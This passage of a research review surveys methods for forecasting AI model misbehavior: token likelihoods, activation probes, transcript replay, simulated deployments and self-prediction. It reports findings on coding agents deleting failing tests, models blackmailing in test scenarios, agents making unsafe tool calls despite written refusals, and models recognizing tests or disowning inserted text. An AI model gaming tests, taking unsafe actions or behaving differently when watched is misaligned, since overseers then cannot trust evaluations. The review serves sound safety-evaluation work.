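| Problems with numeric answers | 19.4% | 31.2% | 9.9% |

In these cases, the direct answer was also the final one. A direct score would have predicted Qwen3-4B's choice of tool well but its numeric answers poorly.

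Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of queries. Averaging the results in the table, weighted by the number of examples, gives 37%. The 32% figure is close to the rate that remains after they filter out changes that last only a few sentences. Both figures depend on the mix of tasks, since numeric problems alone would have given about 80%.

After the last change, Qwen3-4B wrote another 760 tokens on average. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) found that five reasoning models generated 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) scored the answer after each step and found that its probability often jumped in a single step, well before the trace ended, and then stayed high.

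An evaluator who stops halfway may miss a later change of answer, because the last change can't be identified until the trace is complete. Min and colleagues tested a rule that stops the reasoning as soon as consecutive forced answers agree. Across five benchmarks, it cut the average accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 81.7% to 23.2%. Their own method also checks whether the reasoning has started to repeat itself and whether the model is confident in its answer. It kept accuracy about the same while using 26% fewer tokens.

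There is a mathematical reason for caution as well. After the first k sentences of a trace, the probability that the model will end up giving answer a is

$$p(a \mid x, r_{\le k}) = \sum_s p(s \mid x, r_{\le k})\, p(a \mid x, r_{\le k}, s),$$

where s runs over all the ways the trace could continue. A forced answer gives only the term in which the trace stops at once. This is the problem with the empty trace again, moved to a later point. A forced answer that stays constant along one trace may still change along another.

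### Reading the answer from inside the network

Researchers also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the final answer from the model's internal activations. The model itself never computes the probe's output, so that output is not a likelihood.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) applied probes to five small models just before they began reasoning. On yes-or-no questions about anachronisms and social norms, the probes predicted the final answer almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.988. On logical deduction, the AUC was between 0.69 and 0.88. This fits how much the models needed to reason on each task, since reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logical deduction from 65% to 90% but made little difference on social norms.

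A probe like this could be a shortcut for the sum over traces. It is trained on answers the model gave after many different traces, so it learns what usually happens after reasoning and needs no trace at test time. But a high AUC shows only that the probe ranks cases well, not that its scores match the actual frequencies.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied probes throughout the reasoning traces of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probes could often predict the model's final answer from the start. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the probes started near chance and improved gradually.

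In tool use, too, some errors can be predicted before the model reasons, while others are much easier to detect afterward. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) could sometimes predict, before a model wrote any reasoning tokens, whether it would call a tool. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) found that missed calls, where a model should have used a tool but didn't, were already fairly easy to detect before reasoning, with an average precision of 0.81 to 0.93 (1 is perfect). Needless calls by Qwen3-4B were much harder to detect at that point, with an average precision of 0.08, which rose to 0.68 by the end of reasoning.

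### A readable answer may not be a decision

Even when a probe can read a model's answer in advance, the model may not have decided, because the answer can still depend on the reasoning trace. In Cox and colleagues' experiments, a probe predicted Gemma 2 9B's answers to questions about sports with an AUC of 0.956, yet 52% of the answers changed when the researchers replaced the trace with dots. This was an exception, since the dots changed 20% or fewer of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But replacing the trace with one that contained a mistake changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model, even though the probes had predicted those answers almost perfectly.

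Han, Kim and Jeon described another problem in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026). A reasoning trace often includes several candidate answers before the final one. Just before each name appears, the activations must contain the information needed to write it, so a probe may detect the upcoming word rather than a decision. They tested this on puzzles with several possible answers, at the point where Qwen3.5-4B was about to name a wrong candidate. One probe predicted the next name correctly 96.6% of the time. A second probe, trained on the same activations to predict the final answer, was correct only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% by chance.

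An exploratory test swapped in the internal state from just before a different name. The model then wrote that name 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of runs, compared with 0.3% without a swap.

The order was reversed on MMLU questions with Qwen3-8B, where the final answer was easier to read than the next option mentioned. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, and the probe for the next option beat its own by 23. The final-answer probe was well above its baseline even before the trace had mentioned any option, which agrees with Boppana and colleagues' findings on MMLU. Han and colleagues can't tell what reversed the order, because their two experiments differed in the model, the task, the type of probe and the positions in the trace. They conclude that even when a probe reads the final answer well, it does not show when the model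 committed to that answer.

The distinction matters less for forecasting than for explaining how models reason, because an evaluator needs the prediction to be right, whether or not the model has "decided". But a probe that tracks the next word will change its forecast each time the trace mentions another option.

### Which runs the studies count

Cox and colleagues replaced traces only in runs where the model answered correctly, and Han and colleagues' puzzle results also leave out wrong answers. This excluded few of Qwen3.5-4B's answers, because it solved 98.7% of the puzzles, but about half of those from Llama-3.1-8B, which showed the same pattern but solved only 51%.

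A study that keeps only the runs where the model answers correctly can underestimate how often reasoning changes the answer. Suppose that out of 100 questions, a model is right both with and without reasoning on 75, right only with reasoning on 15, right only without it on 5, and wrong both times, with the same answer, on 5. Reasoning changes 20% of all answers, but only 17% of the 90 that are right after reasoning and half of the 10 that are wrong. If the honest answer counts as the correct one, such a study also drops every dishonest response.

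Han and colleagues' MMLU experiment included 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong. On these, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time. This is encouraging for forecasting behavior, since the probe tracked what the model would say rather than what was true.

Trace length also affects which runs are left to study. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether Qwen3-8B would solve a mathematics problem. Their AUC was 0.84 after only four reasoning tokens. It was lower among easy problems alone (0.77) and hard ones alone (0.72), so part of the signal was how difficult the problem looked. The probes seemed to get worse later in the traces, but easy problems tended to finish sooner. Only 566 of the 1,500 traces were long enough to test at 512 tokens, and most of those were for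 hard problems.

A probe for dishonesty would need training examples from both honest and dishonest runs, which are hard to collect if dishonesty is rare.

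## Do likelihoods forecast what an agent does over many steps?

An agent's run is like a reasoning trace that the model only partly writes. The agent takes an action, such as running a command, reads the result and acts again, sometimes hundreds of times. At a known point in a run, the likelihood of an action forecasts the next step. To forecast the whole run, an evaluator also needs to know which situations the agent will encounter, which requires either real runs or a good simulation of its environment.

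### The part of a run that the model controls

Let $a_t$ be the agent's action at step t and $o_t$ the observation it gets back, such as a tool's output or a user's reply. Let $h_t$ be everything in the context before the action. The probability of a run τ with N steps is

$$p(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p_{\text{model}}(a_t \mid h_t)\; p_{\text{env}}(o_t \mid h_t, a_t).$$

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) splits runs in a similar way. Scoring the actions gives the first factor, the probability of the model's action, at every step. The second factor, the probability of the environment's response, depends on conditions such as which files exist and whether a website is up. The model also assigns probabilities to the text of a tool's output, but an evaluator should leave those tokens out because their probabilities are only the model's estimate of what the tool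 will return.

Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test 20% of the time and never deletes a passing one. If tests fail in 10% of laboratory runs and 40% of users' runs, the agent deletes a test in 2% of laboratory runs and 8% of users' runs, even though the model's likelihoods are the same in both settings.

Action likelihoods also depend on the scaffold, the software that writes the agent's prompts, passes its commands to the tools and adds the results to the context. An evaluator who scores actions under a different scaffold therefore scores them in a different context. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, count the scaffold as part of the agent and the tools as part of the environment.

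The environment drops out of one useful calculation. If models A and B face the same environment, the ratio of their probabilities for the same run depends only on the actions:

$$\frac{p_A(\tau \mid x)}{p_B(\tau \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{N} \frac{p_A(a_t \mid h_t)}{p_B(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

In principle, these ratios could serve as importance-sampling weights for forecasting a new model's behavior from an old model's recorded runs. But if the new model is 10% more likely than the old model to take each of the 50 actions in a run, that run gets a weight of about 117, and a few runs can dominate the estimate.

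### Small rates over many steps

If an agent takes a bad action with probability q at each of n steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one bad action is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

If steps are independent, a behavior with a 1% chance at each step has about a 39% chance of occurring at least once in 50 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply the same reasoning to success. An agent that gets each step right with probability p has a 50% chance of completing $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ steps without a mistake, which is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. A small error in the estimated rate per step can therefore make a forecast for the whole run badly wrong.

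Real steps are not independent. If the 1% comes from one task in 100 that provokes a bad action at every step, only 1% of runs contain a bad action. If no run ever contains more than one, 50% of runs do. An evaluator who knows only the rate per step can't tell these cases apart. The exact formula needs $\lambda_t$, the rate of bad actions at step t among runs that have had none so far:

$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - \lambda_t).$$

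Most evidence on how such rates change during a run is about mistakes, not misbehavior. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B answering without reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier totals were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, though recent models that reason before answering did not show this effect. If misbehavior follows the same pattern, a small lapse early in a run could make a serious one more likely later, and an evaluator who scored actions only in transcripts without earlier lapses would miss the increase.

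Other researchers have tried to infer how the failure rate changes during a task from how success falls with task length. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time explained the results on one set of research-engineering tasks. Ord changed position in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because a new analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the failure rate falls as a task continues.

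Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that that conclusion doesn't follow from the data. Suppose half of all tasks have a 10% chance of failure at each step and the other half have 1%. The average failure rate is 5.5% at the first step. After 20 successful steps, most of the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, so the average falls to about 2.2%, even though each task's failure rate hasn't changed.

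Running each task more than once helps separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within a task, succeeding twice at a ten-minute task is as likely as succeeding once at a twenty-minute task of the same kind. If the rate rises during a task, a single task with the same chance of success as the two ten-minute runs is shorter than twenty minutes.

But this comparison assumes that the first ten minutes of a long task are as hard as a ten-minute task. Zhao tested a similar assumption in four experiments with two open reasoning models. Each time, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same opening steps. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. So an action may have a different probability in a longer task than in a short test, even at the first step.

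### Scoring the next action in a transcript

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by starting from a recorded run. They cut the transcript just before a decision, such as whether to delete a database, then either compute the probability the model assigns to the bad action or sample its next action many times. Tool calls are easier to score than lies because they follow a fixed format. The probability of a tool's name can cover every call to that tool, whatever the arguments, but it leaves out other tools the agent could use to do the same damage.

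Scoring can also be combined with ordinary runs. Let S be the set of bad actions. The chance that a run contains at least one is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} p(S \mid h_t)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{no bad action before } t]\right],$$

where the average is over complete runs of the agent. These runs take care of the environment, and the likelihoods replace only the last random draw at each step. As with rare tokens, this can measure a risk that never shows up in the sampled runs, but not one concentrated in situations that those runs never reach. If the agent reasons before each action, the evaluator also has to score the action after the reasoning.

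The formula requires histories that the model itself produced, but developers often have only transcripts from an older model. Suppose the old model gained administrator access in 1% of runs, the new one gains it in 20%, and the new one deletes the database in 5% of the runs where it has access. Testing the new model on the old transcripts gives a forecast of 0.05%, but the true rate is 1%. Razeghi's distinction between fixed responses and a model's own responses applies here to the agent's whole history.

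The effect of the starting point depends on the task. Ríos-García and colleagues started science agents partway through earlier runs, repeating the recorded tool calls so that the environment was in the right state. When the task followed a standard procedure, such as training a program to predict a material's properties, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise the success rate. When the task was to identify an unknown molecule, the success rate rose only if the agent was given nearly all of a successful run.

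Editing a transcript by hand can also give a misleading result. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested models in scenarios where they could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Inserting handwritten sentences, or sentences from other reasoning traces, into the reasoning had almost no effect on what the models did. Sentences with the intended meaning had larger effects when the model itself had generated them at that point. An evaluator who used only handwritten sentences might have concluded that the reasoning didn't matter.

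### Can models tell that a transcript isn't theirs?

Replaying a transcript usually means presenting a model with text labeled as its own that it did not write. In June 2026, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice. They wrote 1,527 harmless questions with two options, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and reworded each one seven times. For each model, they kept only the questions on which its preference was consistent. They then inserted text in one of three places:

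- partial reasoning, which the model had to continue
- the first 25 or so words of an answer
- a complete earlier answer, followed by a request for a final choice

The researchers measured detection and resistance. Detection means the model says, when asked afterward, that some of the text was not its own. Resistance means the model's final choice goes against the inserted text.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of insertions that opposed its preference, depending on where they were placed, and never flagged an untouched conversation. With the most helpful prompt tested, it detected 95% of inserted reasoning. It resisted inserted reasoning 48.6% of the time. Across eight models, detection and resistance were almost unrelated (correlation 0.08). When the insertion was a false earlier answer, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference without detecting the insertion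 in 28% of cases. An evaluator therefore can't find the affected runs just by asking the model whether it noticed an insertion.

A mismatch in writing style mainly affected detection, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected resistance.

This makes resistance hard to interpret. If a model returns to its usual answer because it would do so whoever had written the text, the replay gives the right forecast. But if it returns because something about the text seems foreign, the replay underestimates how often it would continue a bad course of action that it had started itself. Suppose a model continues its own misconduct 10% of the time, but never continues misconduct that it recognizes as inserted. If it recognizes 35% of insertions, the replay will show a rate of 6.5%.

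The problem also appears in tests of agents. In one kind of safety test, the transcript shows the model already doing something seriously wrong, and the evaluator checks whether it continues. In 88% of these transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 said the earlier messages were not its own. This figure may overstate how well the model detects messages it didn't write, because it might also disown serious wrongdoing of its own, and the researchers had no examples of that to test.

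On software-repair tasks, models also relied on misleading clues. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini models were more likely to claim successful runs as their own. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every run, including most of its own successful ones. In one case, the testing software had added hidden tags to saved messages from GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue, and removing them changed how often models attributed the messages correctly.

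To control for such differences, Wang and colleagues replaced single turns in otherwise identical conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 was best at telling original turns from replacements, with an AUC of 0.80. But when the researchers just asked models to continue, the models almost never mentioned the replaced turn, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did so unprompted.

For replay tests, Wang and colleagues recommend reporting detection and resistance separately and making inserted text more realistic. It is also useful to run the same test on histories the model wrote and on histories another model wrote. If the rates differ, the source of the transcript is affecting the forecast.

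### Simulating a deployment

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI made the largest comparison between replayed conversations and later behavior, using sampled responses to forecast. They cut off each real ChatGPT conversation after a user's message, had the new model write the next response and used a grader model to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

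The correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates is partly due to the wide range of rates across categories, from around one case to over 100 per 100,000 responses. Any forecast that gets the common and rare categories roughly right will have a high correlation. Predicting what will change from one model to the next is harder.

For changes of at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the correct direction 84% of the time. Williams and colleagues also compared it with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test made from real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. This test covers only disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material. Both methods applied to 13 of the large changes, and the simulation predicted the correct direction for 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for Challenging Prompts.

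Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Many rates barely changed between the two models, so it was hard to improve on assuming no change. Rates also drifted within a single release, often by more than they changed between releases, so even an exact copy of last month's conversations would not have given perfect forecasts.

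The worst miss was GPT-5.4's use of its browser tool as a calculator, which was 21 times as common as predicted. To find out where such errors came from, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond to its own recorded conversations as well as GPT-5.2's. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for GPT-5.4's rate of misbehavior on conversations from GPT-5.2, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for its rate on its own, and $r_{5.4}$ for its real rate after release. Then

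$$\log \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_{5.4}} = \log \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r_{5.4}} + \log \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}.$$

The left side is the total error. The first term on the right is the error from the environment, since the model and the source of the conversations are the same as in real use. The last term is the error from using older conversations. These two errors can cancel, so if a poor simulation halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

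Most of the largest errors, including the calculator one, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used for sampling and the software that serves users, which they have since fixed. This suggests that an older model's conversations can be a reasonable starting point for replay. But these were mostly chats, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related. A new model that acts very differently from the old one would soon diverge from the recorded conversations.

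The simulation also avoids most evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognizes that it is being tested and may behave differently. When another copy of GPT-5.2 read complete conversations and judged whether they were tests, it labeled at least 98.9% of traditional tests and 5.4% of real conversations as tests. GPT-5.2 also reasoned about how it was being overseen or graded in 62% to 76% of responses to alignment tests, but in only 0.12% of real conversations. On every measure, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, so this check doesn't show whether a new model would notice that an older one had written the earlier turns.

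Each simulated chat covers only the next response, so it doesn't show how misbehavior builds up over a conversation. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments. Agents are harder to simulate because a single response can involve hundreds of tool calls, and developers can't safely run an untested model on live systems. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 recorded coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool outputs and read-only versions of network services. A judge model then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of these resources.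 GPT-5.4's misbehavior rates in simulated sessions were also similar to its real ones.

Outsiders can use the method with public data, though less accurately. When Williams and colleagues started from WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

### Comparisons with completed runs

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether likelihoods forecast an agent's harmful actions over many steps. Such a test would score the likelihood of harmful actions throughout an agent's runs, turn the scores into a predicted rate, and compare that rate with how often complete runs contain those actions. Researchers have instead compared token probabilities with whether agents succeed at their tasks.

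Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested three coding models on three kinds of tasks with up to ten turns each. A confidence score based on the agent's own token probabilities predicted success with an AUC between 0.45 and 0.70. Probes trained on the models' internal activations did better in all nine combinations of model and task, and the best reached 0.70 to 0.84. Zhang and colleagues found that token probabilities were similarly weak predictors for agents answering difficult questions with tools. The table gives AUCs for predicting whether the final answer was correct. The last column is for a simple classifier that uses some or all of 48 features of how the token probabilities varied during the run.

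| Questions | Average over last step | Average over whole run | Trained classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.699 | 0.692 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.614 | 0.649 | 0.706 |
| HLE (very hard questions) | 0.604 | 0.551 | 0.644 |

These weak results make sense because token probabilities measure how likely the agent was to take its actions, while success also depends on what those actions do. For example, an agent can be almost certain to run a command that fails. Averaging over a whole run also gives a single disastrous command very little weight among thousands of routine tokens.

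Training can reverse the relationship between low entropy (token probabilities concentrated on a few options) and success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a model to state its chance of success at every step of a task. Before training, low entropy predicted success better than the model's stated confidence did. After training, low entropy weakly predicted failure in two of the three environments, with AUCs of 0.40 and 0.43.

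Hathidara also found that a predictor using only the step number and the length of the agent's output had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.86, presumably because failing runs tend to go on longer. If a study pools early and late steps, almost any measure that changes during a run can therefore look predictive. Comparing runs at the same step number avoids this problem.

Answers to single questions can provide some evidence of an agent's abilities. Ríos-García and colleagues estimated three models' reasoning ability from short questions in each of eight scientific fields and used the estimates to help explain the models' success as agents. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that their statistical model explained, while the choice of scaffold accounted for only 1.5%. This evidence is limited because it comes from only three models, and it concerns what agents can do, not whether they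 misbehave.

Single-turn answers can be a poor guide to an agent's misbehavior. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote matching requests for an ordinary chat and for an agent with tools in finance, healthcare, education and law. They used fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls, such as retrieving protected data or skipping a required approval. The last column of the table covers only harmful requests that the model had refused in chat.

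| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused requests that still led to an unsafe tool call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Llama refused about as often as Qwen in chat, but it was much more likely to keep refusing when it had tools. Command R's low rate is less reassuring than it looks, because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Some of the gap between the two settings may come from the wording of the requests rather than from having tools, since the agent versions named specific tools.

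*Mind the GAP* (2026), an earlier paper, also found that refusals in text often did not carry over to tool calls. It cites a study in which a GPT-4o browser agent pursued 98 of 100 harmful goals under reworded prompts, although it had refused the same requests in chat.

A model can refuse a request in writing and still carry it out. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of the harmful tool calls that seven models made came with a written refusal in the same turn. An evaluator who scored only the refusal could correctly predict that the model would write it and still miss the harmful call. To predict the call, the evaluator has to score its likelihood separately, with the tools in the context.

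## Can a model say what it would do better than its likelihoods show?

An evaluator could also ask the model what it would do. A single self-prediction can cover every wording of a behavior. If the coding assistant wrote "I would give a false answer about half the time", that prediction would be close to the true rate of at least 0.51, and the evaluator wouldn't have to write false responses and score them one by one. Asking is also possible when a company hides its model's token probabilities. But models without special training have predicted themselves poorly in most tests, and in the broadest test so far, asking them about AI systems in general predicted their behavior just as well as asking them about themselves.

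A perfect self-prediction would match the behavior probability. But the model makes its prediction in response to a different prompt, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the two will match.

Researchers test whether a model has privileged access to its own behavior, meaning it can predict that behavior better than another model with the same information can. Accurate self-prediction alone doesn't show this, because almost any model could predict that a chatbot will name Paris as the capital of France. If a model lacks privileged access, an evaluator can get predictions that are at least as good by giving another model the same information.

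### Training a model to predict itself

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced this test in *Looking Inward*. They put a prompt inside a question. For example, they showed a model a list of animals and asked what the second character of its response would be if it were asked to continue the list. They asked about a property of the response because a model asked for the full response could answer the inner prompt as usual. The model had to answer without reasoning, and they compared its answer with its real response to the prompt at temperature 0.

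Binder and colleagues trained each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behavior from six datasets, then tested how well it predicted its own behavior on six others. Before this training, models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. After it, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

Next, they trained a second model to predict the first, using the same number of examples of the first model's behavior. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Since each model was better at predicting itself, the advantage can't come from one model being more capable overall. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about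 10,000 examples, at 35.2%.

They also checked whether the predictions matched how often each behavior occurred. Suppose a model names "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it predicts itself well, it should give "a" as the second character 70% of the time and "e" 30%. The researchers sampled 20 real responses and 20 predictions per prompt at temperature 1. For Llama on the animal task, training reduced the average deviation between predictions and responses from 23.0 to 8.7, while GPT-4o trained on Llama's behavior only reached 21.3. Llama's improvement is surprising because the training examples contained only the most likely behavior for each prompt, not how often the others occurred.

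In another experiment, the researchers trained the trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behavior. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time, although its training had included no questions about the new behavior.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the network may compute its response internally and then derive the property from it, which they call self-simulation. That would explain why the method failed for long responses. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. Self-prediction would be most useful for long responses like these, since a one-word response is easy to score or sample. The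 researchers acknowledge that, for the tasks they tested, anyone can find out what a model does by running it.

The self-advantage also disappeared for the behavior closest to a safety concern, which was whether Llama would change its answer if a user said "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, did so 76.5% of the time.

### Judgments about language

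Researchers can compare a model's answer to a question about the next word with the probabilities it computes for that word. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) makes this comparison in six models, from a small Flan-T5 to GPT-3.5. For example, an evaluator can read the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly after "The keys to the cabinet", or include that phrase in a prompt that asks which word is most likely to come next. A model that reported its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways.

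On tests of grammar and meaning, reading a model's probabilities directly nearly always gave more accurate results than asking the model. The two methods also agreed less as the question became less like next-word prediction, for instance when the model was asked which of two complete sentences was better.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, turned this into a test of privileged access. For two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ that differ slightly, they computed

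$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log p(s_1) - \log p(s_2)$$

and

$$\Delta_{\text{asked}} = \log p(\text{"1"} \mid q) - \log p(\text{"2"} \mid q),$$

where q is a prompt that numbers the sentences and asks which is better English. They averaged the second quantity over both orders of the sentences. The first is a likelihood margin between the sentences themselves, and the second is a margin between two possible answers to a question about them.

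The study tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights on 294 sentence pairs that were hard enough for the results to vary. Even within a single model, the correlation between the two margins never exceeded 0.25. Both methods usually identified the grammatical sentence, so the models had understood the question.

Song and colleagues also object to the way Binder and colleagues tested for privileged access. Two models trained on different data tend to give high probability to different responses, so each may predict itself best only because its guesses and its behavior come from the same training. Song and colleagues therefore included versions of one model that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. A model's judgments matched its own likelihoods no better than they matched those of another version. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible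 next words, gave the same result.

This is good evidence against privileged access to grammatical knowledge but weaker evidence about self-prediction, because the prompts asked which sentence was better English, not which one the model would be more likely to write. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) also points out that the conclusion is based on not finding an effect, and discusses the possibility that models use different knowledge to judge sentences than to generate them. If so, a model could judge grammar very well even if its judgments revealed little about what it writes.

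### Forecasting a choice before reasoning

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., March 2026) introduced Introspect-Bench, which tests self-prediction without fine-tuning. In one task, a model predicts a particular word of its response. In another, it sees a response it wrote and must pick which of several paraphrased prompts produced it. In a third, it writes clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of itself to guess. Models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). However, the other models came from different families or were different versions, so the objection raised by Song and colleagues applies too. A comparison with near-twins would help settle whether the advantage needs privileged access.

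The fourth task is the most relevant to models that reason. It uses 196 moral dilemmas, each with two options, that had divided three judge models. For each dilemma, the researchers obtained three pairs of probabilities:

- the average of what the model wrote after reasoning step by step, over ten attempts
- what it wrote when asked to answer at once
- what it wrote when asked to forecast, without reasoning, where its reasoning would lead

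GPT-5.2's forecast was closer to the probabilities it gave after reasoning than its immediate answer was. If this holds more widely, an evaluator could ask for a forecast instead of sampling many reasoning traces.

But all three are percentages that the model wrote in its replies, not token likelihoods. Even the "reasoned choice" is a written probability of taking each action, so the test shows that GPT-5.2 can partly forecast what it will later write about itself. It doesn't show whether the forecast is more accurate than the likelihood of option A scored right after the dilemma, or whether the forecast predicts how often the model would choose A.

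The forecast could also score better because it is more cautious. Naphade and colleagues measured closeness by KL divergence, which penalizes confident errors heavily. Suppose a model writes 70% for option A after reasoning. An immediate answer of 95% has a divergence of 0.32, while a forecast of 50% has a divergence of 0.08, even though it gives no information about which option the model will prefer. Comparing the forecasts with a constant 50% would show whether caution explains the result.

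### A test with nine kinds of behavior

The broadest test of self-prediction is *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026), which used nine evaluations of behavior such as sycophancy, discrimination, reward hacking, lying under pressure and breaking company policy as an agent. It tested six small and medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve configurations.

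Each evaluation covers many situations. For sycophancy, a situation is a school or university subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The model predicts its rate in each situation, and Blandfort and Pawar correlate the predicted and measured rates. A high score therefore means the model tends to predict higher rates where it misbehaves more, even if its predicted rates are all too low.

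They tried 15 ways of making predictions. This table shows the average correlation for the main ones and for some of the comparisons.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Model asked about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Model asked about itself, given its measured rates in other situations | 0.19 |
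| Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record | 0.28 |
| Model asked about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Same question about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Model's behavior in newly generated scenarios | 0.14 |
| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | 0.53 |

When asked directly, models could barely predict where they would misbehave. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to pushback in any subject. Showing models the exact questions improved their predictions, but they did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about "capable AI agents in general". The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance.

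The 0.35 correlation for other models' answers is partly due to averaging, which removes noise from individual answers. A fairer comparison is between how well one model's answers fit its own behavior and how well they fit other models' behavior. Those correlations were 0.27 and 0.25, a difference of only 0.02.

The 0.53 comes from measuring other models without asking the tested model anything. It is high because many situations affect all models alike. To estimate how much of the reliable variation is specific to one model, Blandfort and Pawar use

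$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2,$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If these are 0.8 and 0.9, about 21% is specific to the model. The estimate was about 4% for knowledge questions, where all models find the same subjects hard, and up to about 97% for agents following company policy.

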